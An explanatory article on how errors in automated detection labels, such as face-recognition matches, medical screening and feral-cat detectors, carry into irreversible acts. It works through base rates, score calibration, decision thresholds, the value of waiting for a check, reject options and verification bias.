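# Error propagation when automated detection labels drive irreversible actions

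## Detection labels, their errors and acts that cannot be undone

An automated detector is a system that labels a case as belonging to a target class or not. It may label an animal in front of a camera as a feral cat, a patch of tissue on a scan as a tumour, a face in a video as a wanted person's, or a building seen from the air as a military site. Some detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Others apply a fixed rule, such as a limit on heart rate, or look up an old database entry. A person or a machine then acts on the label.

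Most actions based on detection labels are easy to reverse. If a mail filter puts a message in the wrong folder, its owner can move it. But poisoning an animal or removing a healthy breast cannot be undone, and neither can a needless shock from an implanted defibrillator, a term in jail or a missile strike.

In engineering, error propagation means that an error in one quantity carries over into whatever depends on it. When detection labels drive actions, most of the actions can be wrong even if the detector's error rate looks tiny. One reason is that targets are usually rare, so a small error rate among the many non-targets can produce more false labels than correct ones. Another is that the doubt attached to a label tends to get lost before anyone acts on it. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that police arrested Angela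 Lipps, a Tennessee woman, in July 2025 after face recognition software returned her photograph as a lead in a North Dakota fraud case. She spent nearly six months in custody, part of it over unrelated probation matters. In Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions*, which also discusses her case, Maria Lungu and Steven L. Johnson of the University of Virginia blame a habit of treating probabilities as certainties. That is nearly right, but many detectors do not produce a probability at all.

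### From the sensor to the act

Face search illustrates the chain from detection to action, in which each step passes on less information than it received. MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, describes the core of the process in four steps. A camera takes a photo. Software converts the photo into a template, which is a set of numbers. It compares that template with stored ones and gives each comparison a similarity score. Finally, it labels a comparison a "match" if the score is above a threshold that the user has chosen. Somebody then records the label, a person or program decides what to do about it, and the act follows.

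Information is first lost at the sensor. For example, a dark, blurred video frame can match many faces. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (Patrone and Kearsley, 2025) calls part of the uncertainty about any label "inherent" because, when two classes can produce the same measurement, no classifier can use that measurement to tell them apart, however much data it was trained on.

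The software then discards more detail. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), current algorithms shrink a face to something like 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show hairs or skin pores. Human examiners want large images because a mole or scar that is visible in one photo and absent from the other can show that the photos are of different people. The algorithm therefore usually works without the details that would best clear an innocent person.

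The score squeezes whatever is left into a single number, and the reason for the number disappears. A low score can mean two different people, or it can mean one person and a bad photo. The threshold then removes the margin as well: a case that barely cleared it and a case that cleared it easily carry the same label from then on. Lowering the threshold catches more targets and flags more non-targets, and Lungu and Johnson observe that vendors or agencies often make this choice quietly, out of the public's sight. (Where it ought to sit depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

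Some face searches don't use a similarity threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, lists two settings for a police face search in its October 2025 test report: how many top matches to return, and how similar a face must be to be included. American investigators usually leave the similarity setting off, according to the National Academies. The search then always returns the most similar faces on file, even if the wanted person is not among them, and the official who picks one of those faces creates the label.

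The record may hold only the label and perhaps the score, without the image quality, the threshold or the lower-ranked candidates. An act such as an arrest also can't be scaled to match confidence in the label, so it is the same whether the label was nearly certain or barely better than a guess.

### The two errors, and what a positive label is worth

A detector makes a false positive error when it labels a non-target as a target, and a false negative error when it labels a target as a non-target. Its sensitivity is the share of targets it labels as targets, and its specificity is the share of non-targets it labels as non-targets.

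Both rates give the chance of a correct label when the true class is already known. Someone deciding whether to act on a positive label needs to know instead how likely the target is to be real. This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive labels that are correct. It also depends on prevalence, the share of true targets among all the cases the detector processes.

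The derivation takes only counting. Suppose the detector meets N cases, with prevalence p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp.

- There are N × p true targets, and the detector labels N × p × Se of them correctly.
- There are N × (1 − p) non-targets, and it wrongly labels N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) of them as targets.
- The PPV is the first number of labels divided by the sum of both. N cancels, which leaves:

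PPV = (p × Se) / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the evidence given the class into the probability of the class given the evidence.

For example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity might screen 100,000 cases in each of two places, the first with 100 true targets and the second with 10.

| | 100 true targets | 10 true targets |
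|---|---|---|
| Targets labelled as targets | 90 | 9 |
| Targets missed | 10 | 1 |
| Non-targets labelled as targets | 999 | about 1,000 |
| Non-targets labelled as non-targets | 98,901 | about 98,990 |
| PPV | 8.3% | 0.9% |

The same detector's positive labels are wrong eleven times out of twelve in the first setting and more than 99% of the time in the second. Its overall accuracy in the first setting is 99.0%, but a detector that labeled every case a non-target would score 99.9% without finding anything.

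This detector labels 90% of targets and 1% of non-targets, so a positive label multiplies the odds that a case is a target by 90. If those odds start at 1 to 999, they rise to 90 to 999, and the labeled case is still much more likely to be a non-target. The odds after a positive label become even only when about one case in 91 is a target. With 100 targets among 100,000 cases, a PPV of 90% would allow only 10 false positives, so the detector's specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.99%.

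Patrone and Kearsley make the general point that prevalence is a property of the population and can vary independently of what the detector measures for each class. A PPV from a trial therefore applies to the place where the trial was run. If anything, the example overstates how well the detector would perform elsewhere, because it assumes the same specificity in both places, and a new place may have look-alikes that cause more false positives.

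In face search, a good published accuracy figure can be far from the figure an arresting officer needs. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023, searching a database of 12 million mugshots, return the correct entry in 99.9% of searches. The test photos were close to ideal, and the figure is in effect a sensitivity, because it covers only people who are in the database. It does not measure errors in searches for people who are absent, which the National Academies identify as the main source of false matches. Without a threshold, such a search still returns a full list of candidates, all of them wrong. Poor images can also cause errors when the right person is in the database. Given one heavily blurred photo, an algorithm ranked the true match sixteenth.

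### Why a "93% match" need not mean a 93% chance

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability. For faces, *FairCal* (2021) defines a model as calibrated when, among all pairs of images to which it gives the confidence c, the true chance of a match is c. Of every hundred pairs scored 0.93, about ninety-three should show the same person. Few detectors are calibrated without adjustment. Engineers calibrate a detector by running it on pairs whose answer they know and fitting a rising curve from each score to the share of true matches at that score.

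In December 2023 a police investigator in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, noted that a neural-network face search had "revealed a 93% match" to Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. Police later arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in the ACLU of Florida's lawsuit over the arrest, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), but the lawsuit's statement that a 93% score is not a 93% probability does not depend on the outcome. The National Academies had already written that similarity scores cannot be interpreted as probabilities or as a "percentage match". Each developer chooses its own scale, and some run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, one from 0 to 19,000, and another from 0.6 to 0.9. A developer could convert any of these to a scale of 0 to 100 without altering a single comparison, and a score that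 had not looked like a percentage could then appear as "93%".

A higher score of this kind is stronger evidence than a lower one. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) makes this point about one family of forensic scores, but warns that two scores close in value may represent evidence of very different strength.

Even ranking matches by similarity can put them in the wrong order when they involve different groups of people. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, found that the same similarity can mean different chances of a true match, depending on where the two faces fall in the network's internal map. They tested FaceNet, an older network, on a standard set of faces, using one curve to convert similarity into probability for everybody. The curve overstated the chance that a match between Asian faces was correct and understated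 it for white faces. Their method lets the curve vary across regions of the map.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a developer has properly calibrated a score on test pairs of which half were true matches, and the score for one pair is 93%. The odds of a match are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1, and since the test began at even odds, the score has multiplied them by about 13. If the same score appears in a setting where one comparison in a thousand is a true match, the odds are roughly 13 to 999, and the chance of a true match is about 1.3%. A percentage on a screen is therefore reliable only if somebody has calibrated it on a population much like the one at hand.

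### How far an act can be undone

Irreversibility comes in degrees. Some acts can be undone completely, as when a clerk deletes a wrong flag before anyone has used it. Others can be undone but still leave some harm, as when a bank reopens a frozen account after its owner has missed the rent. Some harm can only be compensated with money, which is roughly true for a person who has lost a week's work and liberty in a cell. A death or the loss of an organ is permanent, and payment to the family does not change that. For practical purposes, an act is irreversible when nobody can undo its main harm or make it good. A long jailing meets this definition even though courts award damages for it.

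Canada's federal government has built a scale of this kind into its rules for automated decisions about the public. In its wording before the June 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels, whose effects are "reversible and brief", "likely reversible and short-term", "difficult to reverse", and "irreversible and perpetual". The scale is useful, but it ties reversibility to duration, and some brief effects, such as a night in jail, are irreversible.

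A single wrong act usually leaves harm at several of these degrees. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that Dillon's charges and record are gone but the trauma remains. According to the ACLU of Florida, he also spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck for bond, and his mugshot is still online. A court can deal with the truck and perhaps the money, but the mugshot is harder to remove because nobody controls all the copies.

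Failing to act can be just as irreversible as acting. If screening software labels a scan clear and nobody looks again, a small tumour may have spread by the next appointment. An implanted defibrillator, which mostly works by fixed rules on heart rate and rhythm, may class a lethal rhythm as harmless, and without circulation the brain begins to die within minutes. A missed detection matters less when the system gets another chance before the harm occurs. A feral cat that walks past a poisoning device tonight will often walk past again tomorrow, so a miss usually just delays the poisoning, though the cat may kill more prey in the meantime. The defibrillator gets another chance only if it checks the rhythm again almost at once.

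### Who acts on the label, and when

The opportunities to catch a detector's wrong labels depend on how people use its output. Suppose a camera has a neural network that recognises feral cats. Its operators could wire it to a poison sprayer, have it send each picture to a ranger who decides whether to release the poison, or use it to fill a map of sightings from which somebody plans a baiting campaign the following spring. The detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three cases.

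When a machine acts alone, every protection has to be in place beforehand. A defibrillator has to work this way because there is no time to ask anyone. For decisions about people, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank on data protection, traces this rule, which predates the neural networks it now covers, to a 1995 directive.

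When a person must approve each act, they can review the evidence alongside the label and refuse. The Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision at its two upper levels but lets systems decide alone at the two lower levels. Human approval may still be a weak safeguard. With the detector in the worked example, which has a PPV of 8.3%, an approver who made no mistakes would have to keep rejecting eleven of every twelve labels.

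A person who acts later on a stored label may never see the evidence behind it. *When is a decision automated?* describes an automated tool that the British Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Officers still handled each application, but the risk level determined how closely they examined it. Delay makes this worse. In Dillon's case, more than seven months passed between the face search and the request for a warrant. The judge who signed the warrant the next day had the "93% match" in front of her but, according to the ACLU of Florida, nothing about the poor quality of the image behind it.

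## How sure one must be before an act that cannot be undone

Even if the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case had been a calibrated probability, it would not have settled whether police should arrest him. How sure one must be before acting depends on how much is gained if the act is right and how much is lost if it is wrong. A 93% chance that a message is junk is enough to move it to another folder, but the same chance that a breast contains a tumour may be too low to justify removing the breast.

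### The ordinary threshold

Let p be the probability that a positive label is right. (For an operator who sees only labels, p is the detector's PPV.) Acting on a right label brings a gain G and acting on a wrong one brings a loss L, both measured against doing nothing. The expected value of acting is then

pG − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when

p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong act does as much harm as a right act does good, the threshold is one half. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909, and if it does a hundred times as much, the threshold is about 0.990.

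In medicine this reasoning is associated with Pauker and Kassirer (1980). *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* derives two thresholds, because a doctor can usually order a test before deciding. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treats at once if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and tests first if it is in between.

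The same arithmetic applies to machine learning. Standard classifiers pick the more probable class, which means a threshold of one half, but that is right only if both errors are equally harmful. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his illustration, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a $1,000 payment therefore leaves the bank $1,020 better off than approval would if the payment is fraudulent, and $40 worse off if it is legitimate. The bank should refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above 40/1,060, or about 3.8%. For a $10 payment, the threshold is about 40%.

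G and L are differences between acting and not acting, and it's easy to get them wrong. Elkan found such an error in a well-known set of German credit data, which assign a higher cost to refusing a good customer than to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash in both cases. Whoever drew up the costs had counted a missed profit against a different baseline. With a tumour detector, the likely mistake is to leave the harm an untreated tumour would have done out of G, which makes G too small and the threshold too high.

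### What irreversibility adds

The formula L / (G + L) compares acting now with never acting, and it has no term for whether the act can be undone. Irreversibility may make L larger, but it also means that one should compare acting now with waiting to find out more, which is usually possible.

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, worked this out for land developments that destroy something of uncertain value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest. Keeping the forest for good yields 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it doesn't, an average of 190 at even odds. Keeping it for now and clearing it later yields 140 either way. An owner who waits to learn the forest's value can keep it in the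 good case and clear it in the bad one, for an average of 230. Clearing it today gives up that choice, so it has to yield more than 230, rather than 190, to be the better option.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general proof that learning before choosing gives an average outcome at least as good as choosing first. Someone who learns first can pick the best action for each situation, and can always ignore the extra information. The difference between the two averages is called option value (or quasi-option value, since economists had already used the first name for something else). It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, but the OECD chapter is clear that delay gains nothing if waiting can't resolve the ignorance.

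The argument carries over to detectors with a few numbers. Suppose a right act is worth 10, a wrong one costs 100, and the label has a 95% chance of being right. Somebody could also wait for a decisive check, and the delay would cost 1 if the label turned out to be right. (It costs nothing if the label is wrong, since there was no target to lose.)

| | Label right (95%) | Label wrong (5%) | Expected value |
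|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait for the check, then decide | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |

When p is 0.95, waiting is worth nearly twice as much as acting now, even though p exceeds the ordinary threshold of 0.909 and acting now is better than never acting. An operator who checked only whether p exceeded the threshold would mistakenly act now instead of waiting.

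In general, with a delay cost of c when the label is right, waiting is worth p(G − c). It beats acting now when

(1 − p)L > pc

The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the expected loss from the delay. G drops out because someone who waits still gets the gain, minus c. With these numbers, waiting is better until p exceeds 100/101, or about 0.990. At p = 0.95, acting at once is better only if c is more than 5.26, which is over half the value of a right act.

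Waiting is better in this example because the poisoning cannot be undone. Suppose the act were instead freezing a bank account, and the operator could reverse a mistaken freeze after the check came in, with a total loss of 5. Acting now would then be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, which is more than the 8.55 from waiting, so the operator could freeze the account first and check afterwards.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two quantities that Fisher had treated as formally equivalent: the value of learning, given that one waits, and the net value of waiting, which subtracts the expected loss from delay. In the example, the check is worth 5 to someone who has already decided to wait, and the expected loss from delay is 0.95, so the net value of waiting is 4.05. A high value of learning does not justify waiting if the net value of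 waiting is negative.

The assumption of a free and decisive check is generous. Suppose the check costs 0.9 in every case, perhaps because a ranger has to go and look at the animal. The same comparison then gives two thresholds, much as Pauker and Kassirer found for medical tests. Below a probability of 10% it isn't worth checking, above about 98.1% it's better to act at once, and in between it's better to check first. Checking can therefore enable action as well as prevent it. With p at 0.5, the ordinary rule would leave every such target alone, whereas the check finds the real ones and is worth 3.6 per case on average.

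The check also does not have to be perfect. If it missed one wrong label in five, waiting in the original example would still be worth 7.55. Even a check that caught only one wrong label in five would be slightly better than acting at once, provided it never rejected a correct one. But it must be a confirmation, meaning a second check that draws on evidence the detector did not use, because running the same blurred frame through the same software again does not change p.

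### Passing doubtful cases on

A detector can be built with a reject option, which lets it leave a doubtful case unlabeled and pass it to a person or another test. The classic rule for when to reject a case comes from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

Let p be the probability that a case is a target. If a wrong label carries a loss of 1 and declining to label carries a loss of c, with c below one half, then the expected loss is 1 − p for labelling the case a target, p for labelling it a non-target, and c for declining. Declining has the lowest expected loss when p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system labels a case a target only when p is above 0.8 and a non-target only when p is below 0.2. It doesn't matter whether the true value of p is 0.88 or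 0.96, since both give the same label.

If the two errors do different amounts of harm, each label needs its own limit on the chance of being wrong. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested this with a group of decision-tree models trained to recognise, from weather and river-flow records, days on which the Columbia River was warmer than 18°C and so a danger to salmon. They weighted a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert's review at 1, and call these figures illustrative. If the expert is always right, a "safe" label should go to review once its chance of being wrong passes 1%, and a "warm" label once that chance passes a third.

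Chow's rule sent 31% of the 1,208 test days to review, about 375 days, although the models were right on 92.7% of them and made fewer than 90 errors. The reviews were still worthwhile at the assumed costs. Chow's rule cost 0.416 a day, compared with 0.596 for an automatic threshold adjusted to the costs and 1 for having the expert review all the days. The result depends on which cases go to review. One of the older, hand-built rules sent three quarters of days to the expert and caught 93% of the errors, but the few it missed were so expensive that it cost 1.244 a day, more than reviewing everything.

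The checking load can be much heavier when targets are rare. In the earlier worked example with 100 true targets, only 90 of the detector's 1,089 positive labels were right. If an irreversible act does ten times as much harm when wrong as it does good when right, none of those labels is close to the required 0.909 probability of being right, so someone has to check all 1,089 or leave the targets alone.

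Yu and colleagues show that when reviewers are scarce, they should take the cases with the largest expected saving first, and that each extra review then saves less than the one before. Reviewers raise overall accuracy only if they are right more often than the detector on the cases it passes to them. In the river test, the break-even reviewer accuracy was between 90% and 95%. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, argues that the share of cases a system passes on doesn't show whether its use is acceptable, because that share doesn't measure what happens to the cases afterwards.

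Chow's rule also doesn't account for doubt that comes from novelty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguous cases, which look like both classes, from novel ones, which look like nothing in the training data. A novel case can still get a confident score. For example, a cat detector trained without any images of quolls, which are spotted Australian marsupials, might classify one as a cat with high confidence.

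A separate test of how far a case lies from the training data can catch some of these. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to ten other river stations, such a test flagged every case for review. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. Reviewers were then making every decision, which is perhaps the right outcome on a river that was not in the training data.

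### Objections to pricing irreversible harm

Many people would refuse to measure a death or a year in jail on the same scale as a solved fraud case or a few saved birds. This view has some support in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* criticizes the original threshold model for not explicitly accounting for the decision-maker's values and preferences, so G and L depend on those values as well as on the disease.

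Elkan shows that the threshold depends on a single number, so setting it does not require a price for each outcome. He notes that a cost need not be money and can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. Here the number is L/G, which is how many right acts one would give up to prevent one wrong act. Anyone who runs a detector with a fixed cut-off has already chosen this ratio, knowingly or not. Setting a device to poison at a true probability of 0.95 implies that one wrong kill does at most as much harm as nineteen right kills do good.

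Even the ratio need not be precise to choose between acting now and waiting. In the worked example, waiting is better whenever the loss L is above 19, which is less than twice the gain from a right act, so people who estimate the loss at 50 or at 50,000 would all wait.

Another approach is to set quotas. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes methods in which the user fixes the share of cases that the system must label, so that nobody has to quantify how bad it is to decline a case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the share of declined cases separately for each class. The user thus sets how much work can go to reviewers, and the method performs as well as it can within that limit. A quota can still imply an indefensible trade-off between errors, and the trade-off is harder to notice because nobody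 has written it down.

None of this will persuade someone who holds that no number of right acts makes up for one wrongful death. For that person, L is infinite and the threshold is 1, so no label is enough on its own. This view is coherent for poisoning devices, where missing a cat is a modest loss. It gives no guidance where failing to act can also kill, because the loss is then infinite either way.

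*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* observes that Chow's rule is optimal only if one knows probabilities such as p exactly, which is impossible in practice. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that when the probability estimates are wrong, the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and declined cases. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images.

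The worry is most serious when L is large. In the worked example, acting at once changes from a gain to a loss if the true p is 0.909 instead of 0.95, an error of about four percentage points. High thresholds are also hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues had to recognise a 1% risk of error using 1,195 past days, only about a hundred of which contained errors. Their purpose-built risk model ranked the detector's likely errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but it sent more days to review and cost more.

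The calculation is still useful when p is uncertain. For classifiers whose scores are too extreme but rank cases in roughly the right order, Elkan recommends using known cases to find the score that corresponds to the required probability, and making that score the cut-off. One can also include doubt about the calibration in p. Suppose a detector reports 0.999, but there's a 5% chance that its calibration doesn't hold at a new site, in which case its labels there are right only half the time. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.974. That is below the 0.990 needed to act at once, so the action should wait for the check. Doubt about p usually strengthens the case for waiting, as long as waiting can settle whether the label is correct.

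The people who set L seldom bear the harm it measures. Suppose the operator of the detector in the example bears only a tenth of the harm from a wrong act. For the operator, L is then 10, the threshold falls from 0.909 to 0.5, and acting at once is worth 9, compared with 8.55 for waiting. The operator will skip the check even after doing the arithmetic correctly, and the victim of a wrong act will bear most of the loss.

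Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, describe a medical version with made-up numbers. A patient with chest pain has a 5.57% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, and an insurer pays for a scan at 2% or above. If the request lists only the harmless possible causes and the insurer's software treats them as the whole list, the computed risk is 0.1% and the patient gets no scan. If it lists only the dangerous causes, the figure is about 18%. Whoever chooses what goes on the list does not suffer the clinical consequences, which the authors call a form of moral hazard. (They also consider an insurer that pays only when a dangerous cause is more likely than not. The chance here is 30%, so that rule refuses too, although a scan can be worth doing far below one half.)

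Their remedy is to fix the threshold and the risk figures in advance, justify them by the consequences of acting and not acting, and leave a record that others can audit. This seems right but incomplete. A court or a regulator can object to an explicit L of 10 but not to a cut-off in a vendor's settings menu. But publishing the number doesn't hold anyone accountable for a wrong act. If the operator's incentives are the problem, the operator probably shouldn't set L.

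The last objection is that delay can be fatal. There is no time for a second opinion before an implanted defibrillator delivers a shock. The OECD chapter raises the same problem for global warming, where waiting avoids an irreversible expense but allows irreversible damage. The rule accounts for this by including the loss from delay. If a delay would destroy nine tenths of the gain in the worked example, waiting is worth only 0.95, while acting at once is worth 4.5. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the same result for climate policy. If the penalty for irreversible damage during the wait is large enough, it is better to act now than to wait for better information.

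Whether to act now or wait depends partly on whether the chance to act will come again. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) studies decisions made in stages, where some actions expire and others remain available. Under its conditions, an action that remains available can wait as long as the expected gain from the next piece of information is at least as large as the loss from delay. A temporary hold, such as a cage trap, can keep an action from expiring.

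The argument for waiting does not justify waiting forever. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that further observations eventually become worth less than the time they take. In one of its examples, the decision-maker can ignore every observation after the eighth. If no check can arrive in time, the choice is again between acting now and never acting. The threshold is then L / (G + L), which depends on the exact size of L.

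## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

The rules for acting, waiting and checking all depend on p, the chance that a positive label is right, which has to be measured where the detector is used. The methods for measuring it compare labels with a reference standard, the best available check of what a case really was. Most of these methods are older than machine learning, and they work the same way whether the label comes from a neural network, a fixed limit on a blood test or an old database entry.

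### Checking the cases that nobody flagged

Suppose a detector processes 10,000 cases and flags 200 as targets. Its operator checks all 200 and finds that 120 are correct, so the PPV is 60%. The detector flagged all 120 known targets, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Checking only the flagged cases would give that result for any detector, because any targets it missed are among the 9,800 cases that nobody checked.

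The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases too. A 5% sample contains 490 of them. If 2 turn out to be targets, each stands for 20 unflagged cases, so the detector missed about 40 targets. Its sensitivity is 120 / (120 + 40), or 75%.

Two misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 490 runs from about 0.05% to 1.5%, which corresponds to between 5 and 144 missed targets and a sensitivity between 96% and 45%. An operator can sometimes get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling most heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely. For example, the operator might check 400 of the 800 highest-scoring unflagged cases and only 90 of the other 9,000. Each target found in the first group then counts as 2 missed targets, and each one found in the second counts as 100. This works well if nearly all the missed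 targets scored just below the threshold. If they didn't, a single target found among the 90 adds 100 to the count, and the estimate is less precise than one from a simple random sample.

### Verification bias

Checking mainly the flagged cases causes a distortion that medical researchers call verification bias. The usual correction comes from Begg and Greenes (1983). *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with an invented cancer screening programme of 500 patients. Doctors recommend a biopsy to anyone with an abnormal scan, and most of those patients agree. A few patients with normal scans also have a biopsy.

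| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and correctly cleared 35 of 60 healthy patients, a specificity of 58%. The correction applies the cancer rate in each row's biopsies to everyone in that row. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with positive scans (two thirds) and 50 among the 400 with negative scans (one eighth). The scan therefore detected 67 of about 117 cancers, so its corrected sensitivity is 57%, and its corrected specificity is 91%. A hospital that looked only at the biopsies would have wrongly concluded that the scan missed few cancers and raised many false alarms.

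The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the 5 cancers in the second row. It would be 77% with 2 cancers there, 87% with 1, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had no false negatives. They calculated that a single false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%. They also simulated screening programmes with 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the decisive test. The corrected measure of accuracy varied so much between runs that each simulated study was about as informative as one with 100 patients who all had the test.

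The correction also assumes that the detector's output alone determines who gets checked. That assumption fails if a doctor orders a biopsy because the patient looks ill. Even if everyone is checked, using a weaker test for the negatives tends to make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the proper X-ray examination of their arteries. For the other 74, the researchers accepted the absence of evidence of a clot during follow-up as confirmation.

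Researchers often overlook verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found that investigators had failed to recognise it in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and a later review found it in 54% of 112 studies. Those figures are old, but machine learning researchers have since encountered the same problem, which they call "selective labels".

### When the act destroys the evidence

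Some irreversible acts leave evidence of whether the label was right. A pathologist can examine a breast after its removal, and a ranger who finds a poisoned animal can usually tell what it was. The operator can then count wrong acts, though not misses. Other acts destroy that evidence. A missile strike may leave little to inspect, and a prediction about what a person would have done can't be tested once somebody has acted to prevent it.

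Bail is the standard example of a decision that can hide a label's errors. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that nobody can determine, without further assumptions, what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a court detains everyone whom a risk tool labels dangerous, nobody can observe the tool's false positives.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who had been resuscitated after cardiac arrest and admitted to hospital. For 1,429 of them, more than half, nobody can know whether the brain would have recovered, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or another crisis, such as organ failure, intervened first. A developer who counts all those patients as failures to recover trains a model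 largely to predict when doctors will withdraw or limit life support. A pessimistic prediction can also be self-fulfilling, because doctors who believe it may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death is then recorded as a correct prediction.

For each patient, Shen and colleagues used three to five experts' estimates of the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave noticeably different probabilities for those with unknown outcomes. Training their own model to agree better with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. Because the expert estimates are guesses, there is no way to tell which model was right about the patients who died.

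A detector trained only on cases that were checked can rank unchecked cases worse than chance. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three neural networks on electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. The training patients had all undergone catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, and the networks were trained to predict which of them would then have a blocked artery opened or bypassed. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random target above a random non-target, and guessing gives 0.5. The networks' AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among patients who had not been catheterised.

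This happens because a patient with a normal-looking trace usually has a catheterisation only if something else, perhaps severe pain or a blood test, has alarmed the doctor. Patients with normal traces therefore have disease more often in the tested group than in the untested group, and the networks learned this pattern. For untested patients, the comparison had to use deaths and major heart events within 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Models trained only on kinds of heart attack that are visible on the trace did better on the untested patients, at 0.680 to 0.709.

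The direct solution is to run the detector for a while in shadow mode, with its actions disabled, and check a random sample of everything it sees. This works for a poisoning device but not for life support, because someone must decide about treatment whether or not the model is running.

### Errors too rare to see

In the first worked example, a PPV of 90% required a specificity of about 99.99%, or one false positive in 10,000 non-targets. A trial long enough to test such a claim may produce no errors, which is easy to misread as showing that there is no risk.

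The arithmetic is short. If the detector errs at rate r, one trial is clean with probability 1 − r, and n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. *SignalCount* (2026), which is about estimating how many records in a large collection meet some criterion, takes as its upper bound the rate at which an empty sample would still have a 10% chance. The more common choice is 5%, which gives a 95% bound:

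(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the exact numbers: 29 clean trials for a rate below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. A claim of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials, which is a useful comparison for the animal trap trials described later. If 20 non-target animals visited a device each night, reaching that number would take 1,500 nights, or just over four years.

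To be likely to pass, a detector also needs a true error rate well below the claimed one. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed rate, it has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. After one error, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the trial needs about 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

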